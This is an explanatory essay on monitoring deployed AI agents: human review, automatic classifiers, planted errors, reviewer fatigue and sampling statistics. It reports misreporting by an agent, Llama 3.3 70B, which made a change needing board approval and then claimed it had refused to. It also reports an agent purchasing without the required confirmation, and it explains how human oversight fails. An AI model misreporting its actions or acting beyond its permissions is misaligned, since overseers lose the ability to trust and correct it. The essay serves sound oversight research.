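# Monitoring AI agents after release: human review, sampling and rollback

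## AI agents after release: actions, errors and kinds of review

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to act. Besides answering questions as a chatbot does, it can run code, edit records, send messages and move money, usually faster than anyone can check. Whoever deploys an agent must decide which of its actions a person should see, how to undo the harmful ones, and when to take the agent out of service. These decisions make up post-release monitoring, also called post-deployment monitoring. Airlines, banks and hospitals have long faced similar decisions about equipment, transactions and treatments.

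### From a request to an action

There is no agreed definition of an agent. *Trustworthy agents in practice*, a policy paper from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, identifies agents by the loop they work in. The model plans a step, carries it out, observes the result, adjusts, and repeats until it has finished the task or needs a person. The loop involves the model, the harness (the instructions and guardrails it works under), the tools it can use, and the environment, meaning the files, websites and systems it can reach. A version of an agent is one fixed combination of model, instructions, tools and settings, so rewording an instruction or adding a tool creates a new version even if the model stays the same.

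An action is one use of a tool. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026), a study of nearly a million tool uses by agents of Anthropic's customers, uses the same unit because Anthropic could see single uses but had no reliable way to join them into sessions. Ten actions can each look harmless but together lead to a bad outcome, which a review of single actions may miss.

In the retail part of Yao and colleagues' *τ-bench* (2024), a test in which an agent serves simulated customers, the agent works with databases of users, products and orders. According to *CAST* (2026), a paper on training tool-using agents, it has 15 tools, seven of which write to the records. Suppose a customer writes that her new kettle is too small and asks for the larger one. The agent finds her user number from her email address, fetches the order, and fetches the product details to check on the larger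 kettle. None of these three actions changes the records. The agent's written policy, reproduced in *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025), requires it to establish who the customer is, list the details of the exchange, and get an explicit yes before it updates the database. She says yes, and the agent enters the exchange as its fourth action.

That fourth action takes a second, but its effects last for days. The warehouse packs a new kettle, the shop charges her card for the difference in price, and the returns desk waits for the old one. The retailer keeps a log of what the agent did. In *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) propose that all such logs share a format and record which model ran, which tools it used and what data it accessed. They doubt that anyone can keep everything, because storing and processing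 every model call, reasoning step and tool use quickly becomes impractical, and several companies often hold parts of the data without sharing them.

A complete log will show that the agent swapped one item for another on a certain order and that the database accepted the change, but a reviewer would need the conversation to find out whether the customer meant that order. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a study based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, describe a gap between goal, plan and execution, where a model can misread the goal, plan badly, or carry out a sound plan wrongly. A harmful error can enter at any of these points. A harmful error is any action that causes damage the agent's user did not ask for, whatever the cause. The cause might be a misread request, a wrong price in the database, or a prompt injection, which is an instruction that an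 attacker has hidden in material the agent reads.

### Why tests before release do not settle the matter

Developers test agents before release, and these tests are useful. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models from early 2024 to mid-2026 on two sets of tasks, one of which was τ-bench's airline customer service. The most recent leading models broke the service rules much less often than their predecessors. But the same experiments also show that a single score leaves out a lot.

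The researchers ran every task five times, with the models' deliberate randomness switched off where the settings allowed it. Models that could solve a task often failed to solve it again. The researchers measured consistency as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of successful runs on a task. The result is 1 for an agent that always succeeds or always fails, and 0 for one that succeeds half the time. An agent that correctly grants a refund in three of five identical conversations scores (0.2)² = 0.04. Consistency was low across all the models, and the smaller ones were often at least as consistent as the larger ones.

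The inputs an agent receives also change. Some models did clearly worse when the researchers paraphrased instructions without altering their meaning, although most performed well with broken tools and rearranged data. The tests covered only some of the disturbances that a working agent meets. The customer-service results rest on just 26 tasks, because other researchers had found mistakes in 24 of the original 50.

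A more basic difficulty is that nobody can list in advance what customers will ask. Engineers define the reliability of a pump as the probability that it works without failure for a set time under set conditions. This definition requires a clear notion of failure, a known pattern of demands and limits on the conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that all of these are ill-defined for an agent that reads free text and works with changing software. A set of test tasks is therefore a guess at the demands, and the set is usually small. The retail part of τ-bench has 115 tasks. If one action in 500 is a harmful error, even 115 actions from real traffic would contain no harmful errors about four times in five. A test result also applies only to the version tested, since an update can change how the agent fails.

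### The state of monitoring practice

In March 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4), a survey of the field by Rao, Keller and colleagues. They first drafted a list of kinds of monitoring from 23 papers. They held three workshops in April and May 2025 with more than 250 participants from government, industry, universities and civil society, extended their reading to 87 papers, and sorted the workshop remarks and excerpts from the papers by theme. The report lists what practitioners find difficult, but does not measure how often monitoring fails or which methods work.

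The catalogue has six categories:

- functionality: whether the system still works as intended
- operations: whether the service runs steadily on its infrastructure
- human factors: how people and the system interact, including the quality and transparency of its output
- security: where the system is open to attack and misuse
- compliance: whether it keeps to laws, standards and internal rules
- large-scale impacts: its wider effects on human flourishing

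The review of an agent's actions belongs mainly under functionality. Human factors come into it too, because people do much of the reviewing.

Rao and colleagues record several difficulties in monitoring AI agents. Participants asked whether anyone had established a baseline for normal performance, and how far a system must stray from it before someone steps in. Without a baseline, a retailer that finds six errors in a month cannot tell whether six is many. Correct answers to compare against are often late, expensive or unavailable; a shop may learn of a wrong exchange only when the customer complains. Logs are scattered across separate systems, and there is no mature standard for agent identifiers, which makes it harder to trace an action to the agent that took it. Long agent tasks are expensive to monitor, and people may be unable to keep up with the speed of the work. Some participants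 were unsure what should happen once monitoring turns up an anomaly. The report leaves open how often to monitor, whether to do so according to risk, and how to divide the work between software and people.

Organisations have meanwhile relied on people and limited how much their agents do without intervention. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), by researchers from UC Berkeley, Stanford, IBM and elsewhere, drew on 20 case studies and a survey of 86 practitioners. It found that 68% of agents in use take at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and that 74% depend mainly on human evaluation. Similarly, Anthropic estimates that a person is involved in some way in 73% of its customers' tool uses. This reliance on people probably cannot last, because agents are gaining more tools that act directly, by editing files, running code or executing transactions. Srikumar and Nguyen report that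 the share of such tools rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026.

### When a check happens and what it can still prevent

Suppose the agent has misunderstood the customer and is about to exchange her toaster instead of her kettle. How much harm a check can prevent depends on when it happens.

Under prior approval, a person must agree before the agent acts. If that person notices a mistake, it does no harm, but every correct action is delayed too. In τ-bench, the customer must explicitly say yes, but her approval is a limited check because she can see that a toaster is wrong but cannot judge whether the shop's rules permit the exchange. The agent is also only instructed to get her approval, and it can fail to do so. Rabanser and colleagues cite a purchase that OpenAI's Operator agent made without the required user confirmation. A stricter method is to have the software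 block the tool until someone agrees. A person can also approve a whole plan, an option Anthropic introduced in its coding agent because users sometimes tune out repeated requests. This demands less of their attention, but an agent that adjusts as it goes may meet situations the plan did not cover.

Live supervision means a person watches the agent at work and can stop it. The supervisor may be too late to prevent the first mistake but can still prevent later ones, so the method suits long tasks in which one mistake leads to others. It depends on the supervisor understanding what is on the screen. Passi and Singh observe that a pause button doesn't help someone who cannot tell what the agent has done or when to press it. The supervisor also needs to act quickly, because harm can continue until the agent is stopped. In March 2026 an agent inside Meta exposed sensitive user and company data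 for two hours before anyone caught it.

In after-the-fact review, a person examines an action once it has happened. If the parcel is still in the warehouse, the reviewer can cancel the exchange and the customer may never notice. If it has left, the shop can only make amends. This kind of review delays no one and can reveal a fault that would otherwise recur in hundreds of later conversations, but it comes too late to stop an action that nobody can reverse.

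In automatic screening, software, often another AI model, does the first check, which can take place at any of these moments. Partnership on AI is a non-profit that brings together companies, researchers and civil society groups. Its report *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* recommends systems that monitor an agent's behaviour in real time, flag anomalies, and either halt the agent or call in a person. A screen that holds an action back can prevent as much as prior approval can, and unlike a human reviewer it can check every action. But it stops only the errors it detects, and each false flag takes up a reviewer's time.

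### Severity, reversibility and frequency

The value of a check depends on the errors it would stop. An error's severity is how much damage it does. Its reversibility is how fully and easily someone can undo that damage, and for how long. Frequency is the share of actions that are errors.

Partnership on AI classifies financial transactions, deleted or overwritten data and sent messages as irreversible. It treats severity separately, with sensitive personal data and people's health at the high end and scheduling at the low end. The separation is useful because some permanent errors are trivial, such as a spelling mistake in a sent message, while some serious ones can be corrected quickly. If an agent enters the wrong price for every product in a catalogue, an employee can correct the prices in minutes, though not the orders placed in the meantime.

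An average error rate measures only how often an agent fails, so two agents with the same rate can do very different amounts of harm. Rabanser and colleagues imagine two agents that manage files, each of which completes 80% of its tasks. One occasionally misnames a folder. The other has twice permanently deleted shared documents and once overwritten a configuration file that took engineers hours to rebuild.

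Weighting errors by severity helps only partly, because frequent minor errors can produce the same score as rare grave ones. The safety score that Rabanser and colleagues use subtracts from 1 the probability of a rule violation multiplied by its average severity, where a minor violation has a severity of 0.25 and a grave one has a severity of 1. An agent that commits minor violations in 10% of tasks scores 1 − 0.10 × 0.25 = 0.975, the same as an agent that commits grave violations in 2.5% of tasks. The researchers therefore leave safety out of their overall reliability average and treat any decline in it separately.

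Agents with similar average accuracy can need different amounts of human review. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 agent systems on 750 audits of patient records, with a rule for passing some of the agents' verdicts to a clinician. Working alone, two of the systems were right in 72.8% and 72.5% of cases. To meet a reliability target of 76%, the first needed human review of 39.2% of its cases and the second 29.6%. According to the researchers, the amount of review needed depends on whether the wrong verdicts can be told apart from the right ones and sent to a person.

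### A retailer's agent in numbers

A hypothetical retailer's customer-service agent takes 20,000 actions a week. Of these, 160 (0.8%) are irreversible, such as payments to outside accounts and permanent deletions. Anthropic estimated the same share for its customers' agents. About one in 500 of the other 19,840 actions is a harmful error, such as exchanging the wrong item, refunding the wrong order or changing the address on somebody else's account. That amounts to roughly 40 harmful errors a week. The retailer's staff can review 500 actions a week, or 2.5% of the total.

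The error rate among the 160 irreversible actions is unknown. If it were also one in 500, the retailer would have one such error about every three weeks. If it were ten times as high, there would be about three a week, but the error rate over all 20,000 actions would rise only from 0.200% to 0.214%, which a manager watching the overall figure would hardly notice. Staff who reviewed a random sample of the remaining 19,840 actions would also find few errors. A sample of 500 would contain, on average, one of the forty errors, and the reviewer would still have to recognise it.

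## What people catch when they review an agent's actions

A reviewer's catch rate is the share of harmful errors they recognise when they see them. It is much harder to measure than how often people look at an agent's work, which is what most of the large studies measure.

### How much supervision agents get

Anthropic estimates that a person is involved in 73% of its customers' tool uses, based on a random sample of 998,481. Its model Claude classified each one from the surrounding text, and privacy constraints kept the researchers from inspecting the underlying data. Where they could check Claude's answers, it was nearly always right when it found nobody involved, but it sometimes found a person where there was none. They therefore treat 73% as an upper bound. Claude also had no access to any review that a customer's staff carried out later in their own systems. Anthropic estimated in the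 same way that 0.8% of actions are irreversible, but some of those actions may have been simulations.

Agents got less human supervision on harder tasks. People appeared to be involved in 87% of tool uses on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler.

Anthropic can follow whole sessions in Claude Code, its coding agent. People who had used it fewer than 50 times let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share had passed 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among users with around ten sessions to about 9% among experienced users (a turn is one stretch of work between the agent's starting and stopping). Anthropic interprets this as people moving from approving each step to watching and stepping in. But Claude Code asked for approval of every action by default at the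 time, so some users may have switched off a setting they disliked.

People sometimes interrupt an agent without having caught an error. Claude classified a sample of 500,000 interruptions and found that in 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or corrections. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7%, the user had enough help to carry on alone.

Open-source projects keep public records of code review. Programmers propose changes to shared code through pull requests, which others can discuss before anyone accepts them. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that AI agents had written for popular projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. Of these, 61% had no recorded review, 23% were reviewed only by other AI agents, and people visibly took part in reviewing the remaining 16%.

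These figures are weaker evidence of neglect than they look, because a maintainer who reads a change and accepts it without comment leaves no trace, and the researchers had to count that change as unreviewed. Human reviewers also took part in similar shares of agents' pull requests (30.1%) and people's (30.8%) in projects that received both. However, 26% of human comments on agents' changes were instructions to an AI agent, for example to fix a failed check, compared with under 2% of those on people's changes. Using the number of human comments to measure oversight will therefore overestimate it for agents.

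### One dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on whether people catch a dangerous command. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approval did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

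Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) blocked the command. Allowing for chance variation in a sample of this size, the human rate is between about 12% and 16%. Anthropic's automatic check, an AI classifier that judges each action before it runs, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

People also added little to the automatic check. It blocked 800 commands that testers approved. Testers blocked only six of the 116 commands it missed, so adding a tester after the check would have stopped about one in twenty of the commands that got through.

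Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other requests. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people, and those who had already clicked through 50 requests may have been hastier from the start. Even so, 5% is low. Ordinary Claude Code users reject 3% of all permission requests, even though most requests are presumably for harmless commands.

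Anthropic had an interest in the result because it sells a service that people use more when they don't have to stop and approve actions. It published the experiment in the announcement that made the automatic check the default for most subscribers. The test also used dangerous commands of the kind the classifier is designed to block. The vendor's role in recording the approvals gives some protection against bias, but no independent group has repeated the test yet.

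The setting was also artificial. The testers had none of their own code at risk, and a developer who did might have read more carefully. On the other hand, people usually take more care when they know someone is evaluating them. Data from real use support the experiment's result, though less firmly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check involved serious harm that the user had not asked for. But users had chosen their own mode, and a model graded the harm.

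The main limitation is that the experiment tested only one kind of error, a command whose danger is visible in its text. An exchange of the wrong item could be harder to catch because it looks normal in the retailer's log. But the retailer's staff might catch more errors than the testers did, because reviewing actions is their job and the testers were trying to get something else done. The 13.6% figure is therefore not an estimate of the retailer's catch rate, but it is a good reason not to assume a high one. Anthropic still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to working systems.

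Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for a whole task, compared with 3% of single requests. Plans arrive less often, and users probably have opinions about what they propose. The gap is evidence that people engage with plans, but it doesn't show how many harmful plans they would stop, since a user may reject a safe plan in favor of another approach.

### Why reviewers miss errors

Repetition is part of the explanation. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which users who face one request after another stop paying close attention to what they approve. Many users avoid the requests altogether. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without asking, and these rules were often broad enough to allow almost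 any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

Rarity itself makes people miss a larger share of what they are looking for, an effect psychologists have studied with visual search. In a typical experiment, people look for a letter T among many Ls, and the researchers vary how often a T is present. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), which combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications, cites experiments in which people missed about 10% of targets when targets were common and 30–40% when they were rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes a simulated baggage check in which the miss rate quadrupled when the share of bags with a target was reduced from 50% to 1%.

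Signal detection theory helps to explain what changes. It separates a person's ability to tell targets from harmless items, called sensitivity, from the amount of evidence the person wants before reporting a target, called the criterion. If *H* is the share of targets reported and *F* the share of harmless items wrongly reported, then

sensitivity *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

criterion *c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

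where *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. Suppose a reviewer reports 90% of errors and raises false alarms on 10% of harmless actions. Sensitivity is then 2.56 and the criterion is 0. If errors become rare and the criterion rises to 0.9 while sensitivity stays the same, the reviewer reports only 65% of errors, but false alarms fall to about 1.5%.

Caruso and colleagues found this pattern, with a large shift in the criterion and no reliable change in sensitivity. The shift makes some sense because it reduces needless investigations. In a sample of 500 actions with one error, a false-alarm rate of 10% means about 50 of them, while 1.5% means seven or eight. But a reviewer who rarely finds errors stops expecting them, and so becomes more likely to miss the one in the sample.

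Experience seems to offer little protection, since the researchers found no reliable difference between novices and professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners. The size of the shift is less certain. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which may be a sign of publication bias, and more than half of the eligible results lacked usable data. The effect was also stronger when participants learned after every trial whether they had been right, feedback that people who review agents seldom get. In most of the experiments, rare targets appeared in 2–5% of trials, whereas the retailer's errors are at least ten times rarer. Larger drops in frequency came with larger shifts, but that trend can't simply be extended to a reviewer reading refund records.

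Boredom may link the effects of rarity and repetition. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), 60 people each searched 1,420 displays, with a target in either 10% or 50% of them. After a quarter of the displays, the researchers asked them whether they had been thinking about the task or something else. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the difference in how often people missed rare and common targets. The finding rests on participants' own reports, but it suggests a limit to one remedy. Managers can ask reviewers whose criterion is too strict to report more doubtful cases, but this will not help reviewers whose minds are wandering.

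Reviewers are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers who used coding agents, 12 of them from Microsoft, the researchers' own company. The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. When they reviewed its output, many assumed that the agent had done what its plan said, or that passing tests proved the code was correct. They skimmed summaries and tended to defer to the agent when the work was unfamiliar. One developer had released a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier.

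These shortcuts save a lot of time, but they fail in predictable ways. An agent can depart from its plan, and tests miss whatever their author did not think of. A reviewer at the retailer who reads the agent's summary ("customer confirmed the exchange") instead of the conversation takes the same risk. Not all the developers took these shortcuts; one, for example, read and approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, when the participants mostly gave their agents small tasks.

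### Measuring the catch rate with planted errors

Airports measure the attention of their baggage screeners by planting false threats. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, called threat image projection, which many countries require. The software inserts a picture of a gun or an explosive into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. A screener who spots it learns at once that it was artificial. The airport knows how many false threats it inserted, so it can calculate the share each screener found. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take remedial training.

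The same method works for agents, and Mitchell and colleagues recommend it. They also recommend giving reviewers who miss planted errors a break, a different task or retraining. The retailer could copy records of real conversations and alter them so that the agent appears to have exchanged the wrong item or refunded the wrong order. These copies go into the reviewers' queue alongside real actions, and no customer is affected. Planting 15 a week would take up 15 of the 500 weekly reviews and give 60 results after four weeks. If the reviewers catch 42 of the 60, their catch rate is 70%, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 80%.

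Without planted errors, the retailer would have almost no evidence of how well its reviewers catch mistakes. Its reviewers see about one real error a week, and when they miss one, nobody finds out unless the customer complains. A week with no reported errors could mean that the agent did well or that the reviewers weren't paying attention.

Planting errors to measure reviewers' performance can also improve it. In the first experiment by Becker and colleagues, 102 students searched for a T that appeared in 10% of displays. They found more of these targets when the researchers mixed in extra displays with a planted target and told them afterwards where it had been. In a later experiment with 32 people, planted targets raised detection from 68.0% to 75.6%, with no significant rise in false alarms. The researchers conclude that planted targets help mainly by making targets seem more common, and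 that the feedback alone does not explain the benefit. At the retailer, 15 planted errors a week would raise the share of errors in the queue from 0.2% to about 3%.

In another experiment, students searched for both a T and an O, but for 67 of them every planted target was the same letter. They became better at finding that letter but not the other. Eye tracking suggested that planted targets draw people's gaze towards similar shapes. If the same holds for records, a retailer that plants only wrong exchanges won't help its reviewers notice wrong addresses, and may overestimate how many errors they catch. Its planted errors need to cover every kind of error it knows about and be as hard to spot as real ones. Even then, the retailer can't measure how often reviewers catch kinds of error it has never seen.

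*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven earlier attempts to help people find rare targets, including having people search in pairs and making them respond more slowly. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised detection, and they also raised false alarms. In breast screening, where two people can read each image, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve sensitivity over double reading. Having a second person review each action is therefore a serious alternative to planting cases, although it would halve the number of actions the retailer's staff can cover.

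Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, that managers may use the data to judge performance, and that people learn to satisfy a measure once it becomes a target. A reviewer who fears a low score may look for the planted errors and neglect everything that doesn't resemble them.

### How much one person can review

Some professions limit how much a person may check. Cytology screeners examine slides of cells for signs of cancer, and US federal laboratory regulations allow each of them at most 100 slides in 24 hours. Laboratories may not use this maximum as a performance target. A supervisor must also set a personal limit for each screener and reassess it at least every six months.

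Nobody has established a comparable number for people who review agents. If one employee handled all of the retailer's 500 weekly reviews, they would check 100 a day over five days, with just under five minutes per action in an eight-hour day without breaks. The match with the cytology limit is a coincidence, and a conversation about a refund may take far longer to check than a slide. A count of actions can also understate the work. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed felt they had to reread everything each time an agent corrected a mistake, in case the agent had changed something else.

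The decline in Anthropic's experiment, from 17% to 5% after 50 requests, suggests that the length of a single sitting matters as much as the daily total. Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforced breaks, rotation between tasks, and shifts that divide long or high-stakes work among several people. They also suggest recording how long each review takes. If reviews become quicker while the approval rate stays the same, the reviewer may be becoming less attentive.

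The retailer could plant errors to help find its own limit, comparing the share that reviewers catch early in a sitting with the share they catch later. With 30 planted errors early and 30 late, a fall from 80% to 50% would probably be detectable within a month, but a fall of five percentage points would be too small to distinguish from chance variation.

### Approving every action or stepping in when it matters

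Mitchell and colleagues argue that the way companies now build and use agents makes people worse at overseeing them. They draw on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983 as an irony of automation. The more a machine does, the less its operator practises the work and follows the situation, which leaves the operator less prepared for the rare times the machine fails. Agents add to the problem by producing plans, tool uses and explanations faster than anyone can read them.

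In their position paper, the evidence for lasting damage to people's skills comes largely from other kinds of automation, early studies of chatbots and users' own accounts. The evidence that reviewers' attention lapses is much stronger than the evidence that their abilities decay.

Anthropic, by contrast, argues that people need not approve every action as long as they are "in a position to intervene when it matters". It opposes rules that would require approval of each step, saying they create friction without necessarily making anything safer. The 13.6% catch rate supports that objection, since users forced by law to approve thousands of actions would mostly click "approve" without careful review.

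But the objection to constant approval does not show that people will intervene when they should. To intervene, a person has to know that something is going wrong, and the developers in the interviews rarely watched their agents work. Often they didn't need to, because the tasks were short and they checked the result at the end. Tasks are getting longer, though. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest 0.1% of Claude Code's turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) cites the *International AI Safety Report 2026* for the finding that agents' failures pose distinctive risks because people have fewer opportunities to step in.

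An agent can ask for help, so people don't have to watch it constantly. Anthropic reports that on the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. This doesn't help when the agent confidently misreads a request, for example by taking "the larger one" to mean a toaster when the user meant something else.

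Mitchell and colleagues consider several objections to their argument. One is that people may adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions in a plan that is already under way. Another objection is that clearer explanations and better logs will solve the problem. They agree that these would help, but people must still have the attention to read them, and a fluent explanation can make a wrong action more convincing. A third objection is that better-trained models will make oversight unnecessary. They answer that developers often train models on human approval, so if tired reviewers approve whatever is easy to skim, training may reward agents for producing exactly that. This last step is plausible, but they have not observed it in a deployed agent.

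Both sides want to reserve people's attention for decisions that need human judgement, and Mitchell and colleagues favour grouping related actions so that a person can review them together. The two sides disagree about whether someone who has stopped checking individual steps will still notice when to act. Interruption rates cannot settle this because they leave out the times when a user should have interrupted but didn't. A test that plants errors in the middle of long, unattended tasks could settle it.

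Anthropic also bases much of its case on software development, where, as the company acknowledges, people can test and compare results before release. Supervisors have fewer such chances with a customer-service agent, which completes an exchange in about a second and leaves them no time to interrupt.

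## How many actions to sample

If the retailer's staff review all 160 irreversible actions, they have 340 of their 500 weekly reviews left for the other 19,840. If they choose at random, each of those actions has a 1.7% chance of review, so they see an average of 0.7 of the 40 or so harmful errors each week.

A random sample of this size therefore stops very few errors. Its main use is to measure how often the agent goes wrong.

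### The chance of finding an error

Let *p* be the error rate and *c* the catch rate. A single random review finds a harmful error with probability *pc*, because the action has to be an error and the reviewer has to recognise it. The review finds nothing with probability 1 − *pc*, and *n* reviews in a row find nothing with probability (1 − *pc*)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one error is therefore

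1 − (1 − *pc*)ⁿ

If one action in 500 is an error and reviewers never miss one, 340 reviews have a 49% chance (1 − 0.998³⁴⁰) of finding at least one error. If reviewers catch only half of the errors they see, the chance falls to 29% (1 − 0.999³⁴⁰). They would then find no errors in about seven weeks out of ten, even though the agent makes 40 harmful errors a week. Using 15 of the 340 reviews for planted errors, to measure the catch rate, leaves 325 random reviews and lowers the 49% only to 48%.

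Solving the formula for *n* gives the number of reviews needed for a chosen chance of detection. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) does this for audits in which researchers at an AI company must explain their work to an auditor, to show that they understand what AI produced for them. The first three rows below come from that paper, and the last two apply the same formula to rarer failures.

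| Failure rate | Audits for a 50% chance of finding one | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 1% | 69 | 230 | 459 |
| 0.2% | 347 | 1,151 | 2,301 |

Seventeen audits a quarter could be enough for Bodkin and colleagues because they are looking for a general loss of understanding, which would make many audits fail. The retailer would need nearly seven weeks of reviews to be 99% sure of finding one error, and twice as long if its reviewers caught only half of the errors. The table assumes that auditors choose at random and that failures are unrelated. When failures are rarer, Bodkin and colleagues would also have auditors look for signs of risk.

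The same arithmetic applies to tests before release. In *No Task Fails Every Time*, Khurdi (2026) ran nine models repeatedly on simulated company databases and compared each database before and after. No task led to damage on every run. The most capable model caused damage on only one of the 20 tasks, in five runs out of 32, so a single test of that task would have missed it 84% of the time. It takes about 18 runs to bring the chance of missing it below 5%. Khurdi designed the tasks to produce damage fairly often, so these rates don't apply to ordinary work.

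A single catch rate is also a simplification, since reviewers recognise some kinds of error less often than others. If *c* is zero for some kind of error, the formula gives zero however large *n* is. In 12 of 16 runs, one of Khurdi's models, Llama 3.3 70B, made a change that needed a board's approval and then wrote that it had refused to. Anyone who read only the agent's account would have passed all 12. The retailer's reviewers need to see what changed in the records, however many actions they review.

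### What a clean week shows

Suppose the 340 reviews find nothing. The usual way to set an upper limit on the error rate is to ask how high it could be before a clean result became implausible, meaning that it would happen less than 5% of the time. At the limit,

(1 − *pc*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *pc*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *pc* is small, ln(1 − *pc*) is close to −*pc*, and so

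*p* ≈ 3/(*nc*)

If perfect reviewers find no bad actions in a sample of *n*, the 95% upper limit on the rate of bad actions is about 3/*n*, known as the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who had operated on more than 30 patients without seeing a particular complication. After 100 operations without the complication, a surgeon can exclude a risk above 3%, but not a risk of 2%. The approximation is poor for very small samples. After five clean results it gives a limit of 60%, but Khurdi points out that the exact limit is 45%.

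If the retailer's reviewers find no harmful errors in a week's sample of 340 actions, they can conclude only that the error rate is below 3/340, or 0.88%. That would still allow about 175 harmful errors a week. If reviewers catch only half of the errors in the sample, the limit doubles to 1.76%.

Showing that the error rate is below 0.2% takes 3/0.002 = 1,500 reviews, none of which finds an error. That is more than four weeks' work, or nearly nine weeks' if reviewers catch only half of the errors. An agent with an error rate of exactly 0.2% would pass this test 5% of the time, as it should, but an agent with half that error rate would pass only 22% of the time. An agent would need an error rate of about one in 6,700 to have a four-in-five chance of passing. A retailer that sets this test will therefore fail many agents that meet its standard.

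If reviewers find one error in *n* reviews, the limit rises to about 4.7/*n*, so the retailer's figure for the week would go from 0.88% to 1.4%. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* counts this as a weakness of the rule of three, because the calculation is no longer simple once reviewers find an error.

The 95% is easy to misread as the probability that the true rate lies below the limit. Calculating that probability requires a starting belief about the rate, which the analyst then updates using the clean result. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that analysts should state that belief openly and use all the information they have, because deliberately cautious limits can mislead when used in later decisions. This is good advice where relevant records exist, but a retailer with a new agent may have little to base a belief on.

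*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) measures evidence by how far a result should shift belief between two possible rates. By that measure, clean results are much weaker evidence about rare errors than about common ones. If a manager thinks error rates of 0.2% and 0.1% are equally likely, a week with no errors in 340 sampled actions is (0.998/0.999)³⁴⁰, or 0.71, times as probable under the higher rate, so the manager's belief in the higher rate should fall from 50% to 42%. If the two rates were 2% and 1%, the same week should reduce that belief from 50% to 3%.

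### Why the number matters more than the percentage

If three shops' agents each make one harmful error in 500 actions, and each shop's staff review 340 randomly chosen actions a week without missing any errors, the chance of finding at least one error in a week hardly depends on how many actions the agents take. It is 53% for a shop with 2,000 actions a week, 50% for one with 19,840 and 49% for one with two million.

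The small differences arise because reviewers never draw the same action twice, so each harmless action they draw slightly raises the share of errors among those left. *SignalCount* (2026), a paper on estimating counts in large databases, notes that this makes a sample with no errors a little less likely than the simple formula implies. The upper limit is therefore slightly higher than it needs to be.

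If each shop reviewed 1.7% of its actions instead, the smallest would review 34 a week and have a 7% chance of finding an error. The largest would review about 34,000 and find nearly 70 errors, many more than it needs to estimate the error rate. A fixed percentage is easy to state and check, and some laws require one, but it has small operations review too few actions and large ones too many.

Manufacturers' sampling tables require larger samples for bigger batches, but sample size grows more slowly than batch size. *Acceptance Sampling for Agent Output*, a blog post on tianpan.co, gives examples in which a batch of 500 might need a sample of 50 and a batch of 3,200 might need a sample of 125. The post also warns against mixing the output of different workflows in one batch, since each has its own error rate.

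### Dividing the reviews among strata

Most of the retailer's 19,840 reversible actions only look something up, and the worst they usually do is show one customer another's order. The retailer can divide the actions into strata, which are groups of similar actions with their own sampling rates, and focus its reviews where errors are more likely or more serious.

A standard statistical rule sets the number of reviews in each stratum in proportion to

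*N* × *w* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)) ÷ √*t*

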